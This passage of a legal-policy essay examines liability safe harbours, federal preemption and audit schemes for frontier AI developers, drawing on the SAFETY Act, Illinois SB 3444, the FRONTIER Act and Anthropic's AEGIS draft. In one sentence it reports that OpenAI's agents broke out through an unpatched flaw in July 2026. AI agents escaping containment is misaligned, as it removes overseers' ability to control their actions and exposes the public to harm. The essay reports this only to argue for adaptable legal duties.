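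OpenAI has since supported stricter safety rules. It and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill requiring outside safety audits of AI models, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, suggested that the company was responding to a change in the political mood. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a state AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

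These changes concern what developers must do before a disaster. A company can support audits and still want protection from lawsuits. OpenAI has continued to deny liability in the cases over the Florida State University shooting.

### Who checks compliance in other safe harbours?

The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002, lets sellers of anti-terrorism technology, such as airport scanners, apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection from liability. The department examines the technology and can grant one of two levels of protection. The first, called designation, limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance set by the department and rules out punitive damages. The second, called certification, requires a further review of whether the product is safe and works as intended. It gives the seller a defence that victims can defeat only by showing fraud or wilful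 misconduct in the application.

The SAFETY Act requires much more in exchange for protection than SB 3444 does, because an official must first examine each product. But the protection applies only if the homeland security secretary determines that an act of terrorism has occurred, and it has rarely been tested in court. After a gunman fired from its Las Vegas hotel into a concert crowd in 2017, MGM Resorts invoked the Act on the grounds that the concert's security contractor had protection under it. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the Act applied.

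Under the 2025 form of California's SB 813, the state attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend suits over injury or property damage. One version created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Private certifiers may understand the technology better than officials do, but they need customers, and developers would prefer the least demanding certifier. The scheme would therefore have depended on the attorney general's willingness to remove lax certifiers.

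The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, concerns professionals who use AI to serve clients. If a doctor relied on a model's wrong diagnosis, the developer would be immune from the patient's suit, provided it had published the model's specifications and told doctors about its known limits. The developer would have to keep these documents up to date and would lose immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The argument for this immunity is that a trained doctor can judge when to trust the model. That argument does not apply to the widow's case, in which no professional stood between the model and the victims.

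| | Who checks | Protection | What removes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | A court, after the disaster | No liability for critical harms | Intent, recklessness or failure to meet the conditions | Returned to committee in May 2026; not enacted |
| California SB 813 (2025 form) | Private certifiers approved by the state | Help in defending injury and property suits | Evidence of carelessness, in the version with a presumption | Did not pass in 2025 |
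| RISE Act | A court, after the injury | Immunity when professionals use AI for clients | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or outdated documents | Pending in the Senate |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Department of Homeland Security, before protection begins | A liability cap or a nearly complete defence | Fraud or wilful misconduct in the application, for certified products | In force |

### Can federal safety rules displace state damages?

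Congress could protect developers without a safe harbour by preempting, or overriding, the state laws under which victims sue. Preemption is express when a federal statute names the state laws it displaces. It can also be implied, for example when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. A savings clause lists the state laws that survive.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents for overriding state rules on AI. The two precedents had opposite effects on victims' state-law claims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not stop a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages under Oklahoma law over plutonium contamination. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it rejected a patient's claims over a catheter that burst during heart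 surgery, because the federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for devices. The Court held that those requirements included duties that courts enforce by awarding damages.

The wording of a federal AI statute could therefore decide whether victims can sue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports to government. States could still enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers.

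The widow's main claim would almost certainly survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and a duty to read warnings about a dangerous customer is not a duty to publish, audit or report. The developer might have a better argument against a claim that it had a duty to tell the police about the attacker, because such a duty resembles a duty to report an incident. But the widow could reply that this duty also comes from general negligence law.

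The savings clause for general laws would not protect a state version of the ARCH Act, because it targets AI developers. But the FRONTIER Act would probably not displace it, because a duty to pay for catastrophic harm falls outside the three areas the Act preempts. The FRONTIER Act is much more likely to displace California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

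The FRONTIER Act does not mention common law or damages, which leaves room for dispute over whether state damages claims would survive. A June 2026 predecessor, the Great American AI Act, would have expressly preserved common-law remedies, according to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, still judged that draft harmful on balance because it would have displaced so many state AI laws. Adding one sentence to the FRONTIER Act to preserve state damages claims would remove most of the doubt.

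The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks much like the protocols in SB 3444, but gives them no immunity for doing so. They must also follow their frameworks or pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A victim could cite a violation as evidence of negligence. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and Illinois enacted SB 3444, the Illinois law would stop applying, because it contains a clause that ends it when overlapping federal rules appear.

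The bill does protect the auditors. The largest developers would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety at least every six months. These auditors would be immune from suits over any catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the bill defines as the PREP Act does. Without some protection, auditors might be unable to buy insurance against a multibillion-dollar claim. But an auditor that carelessly missed an obvious danger would owe victims nothing, so regulators would have to rely on the threat of revoking its licence to keep it careful.

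### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposed AEGIS Act is harder to assess because it is still changing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating the draft in Congress. The draft would replace some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. In a statement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino says the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and does not absolve companies of liability. If the final text matches this description, it would displace state safety rules but not the widow's claim.

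The draft bill might still take away a state court's power to act before anyone is hurt. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reads one provision as preventing states from enforcing court orders that suspend an AI model. On that reading, the families could claim damages after an attack, but a state judge could not have halted the model beforehand. Cimino has said that Anthropic will revise the preemption language and wants states to keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

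Other federal texts are more explicit about damages. Senator Blackburn's draft would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but the National Law Review notes that the draft expressly preserves generally applicable law, including common law. This exception would protect an ordinary negligence claim, though perhaps not a strict liability statute written for frontier developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who strongly supports preemption and regards conflicting state rules as a serious burden on developers, also preserves common law in his model statute, so victims' claims can survive.

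The danger is greater in broader proposals. Carson (2025), in *A New Section 230*, warned that preemption could shield AI companies from state liability, as Section 230 has shielded online platforms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were considering a bill in September 2026 that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the override covered damages claims and only the government could enforce the duty of care, victims would lose their existing rights without gaining new ones. Congress had not passed a federal AI safety law by early December 2026.

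### What a safe harbour does to safety spending

A well-designed safe harbour can make a developer more careful than strict liability does. In the example of the release with $10 million of expected harm, a $4 million precaution would cut that harm to $5 million. A strictly liable developer that expects to pay for only 60% of any harm would skip the precaution, because it would save only $3 million in expected damages. If the precaution fully protected it from liability, the developer would save $6 million in expected damages and would take the precaution.

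With clear rules, developers also don't have to guess what a jury will demand. One jury might find a developer careless because its filter let a dangerous chemistry question through, while another might accept the same filter because a stricter one would have blocked too many legitimate researchers. A developer that cannot predict the standard may overspend on visible precautions or hold back a useful model.

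But a developer with full protection has no financial reason to take precautions the rules don't require. Suppose its engineers discover that another $1 million of monitoring would prevent $2 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a court might well require the monitoring. Under the safe harbour, the developer wouldn't be liable for the harm either way, so paying for the monitoring would save it nothing.

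Such omissions are likely in frontier AI because the dangers change faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out through a different flaw from the ones staff had just repaired, so a rule that listed the known flaws would not have covered it. A general duty of reasonable care adapts more easily, but courts apply it only after the harm.

It is also difficult to check whether developers follow the rules. Bullock, quoted by thezvi, criticised the AEGIS draft for not requiring the government to license auditors, because unlicensed auditors might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. If a favourable audit also brought immunity from lawsuits, developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

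### Partial protection

The default rule treats compliance with safety rules only as evidence of reasonable care. Developers get a small benefit from complying and still have a reason to go further. But the rule gives less reassurance to a developer that wants to know before release whether its precautions are enough.

A rebuttable presumption offers more certainty. In Texas, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the harm. A victim can overcome the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld relevant information from the government. Both exceptions would be useful for AI, where standards quickly become outdated and developers know more than regulators. The presumption should also require compliance with rules written by an outsider,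 since a developer that wrote its own plan could make it too easy to satisfy.

Suppose such a presumption reduced the widow's chance of proving carelessness from 60% to 40%. Her overall chance of winning would fall from 10.5% to 7%, and the developer's expected liability after the $2 billion attack would fall from $210 million to $140 million, a substantial reward for compliance. Under SB 3444, the expected liability after a chemical attack would be $35 million. The widow could still use the two unread flags to rebut the presumption, so the developer would have a reason to keep monitoring after release. Such a presumption would make no difference under strict liability.

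A legislature could instead protect compliant developers only from punitive damages. New Jersey does this for makers of federally approved drugs, unless they withheld or misrepresented information that regulators required. This protection costs victims the least because they keep their full claim to compensation. It would help a developer less after a catastrophe, because constitutional limits may already cap punitive damages at the amount of compensation. It would also conflict with Weil's proposal, which uses punitive damages after small accidents to make developers pay for catastrophic risks. A developer could comply with every existing rule and still impose such a risk, so a legislature that wanted both measures would have to allow the punitive damages Weil proposes even against compliant developers.
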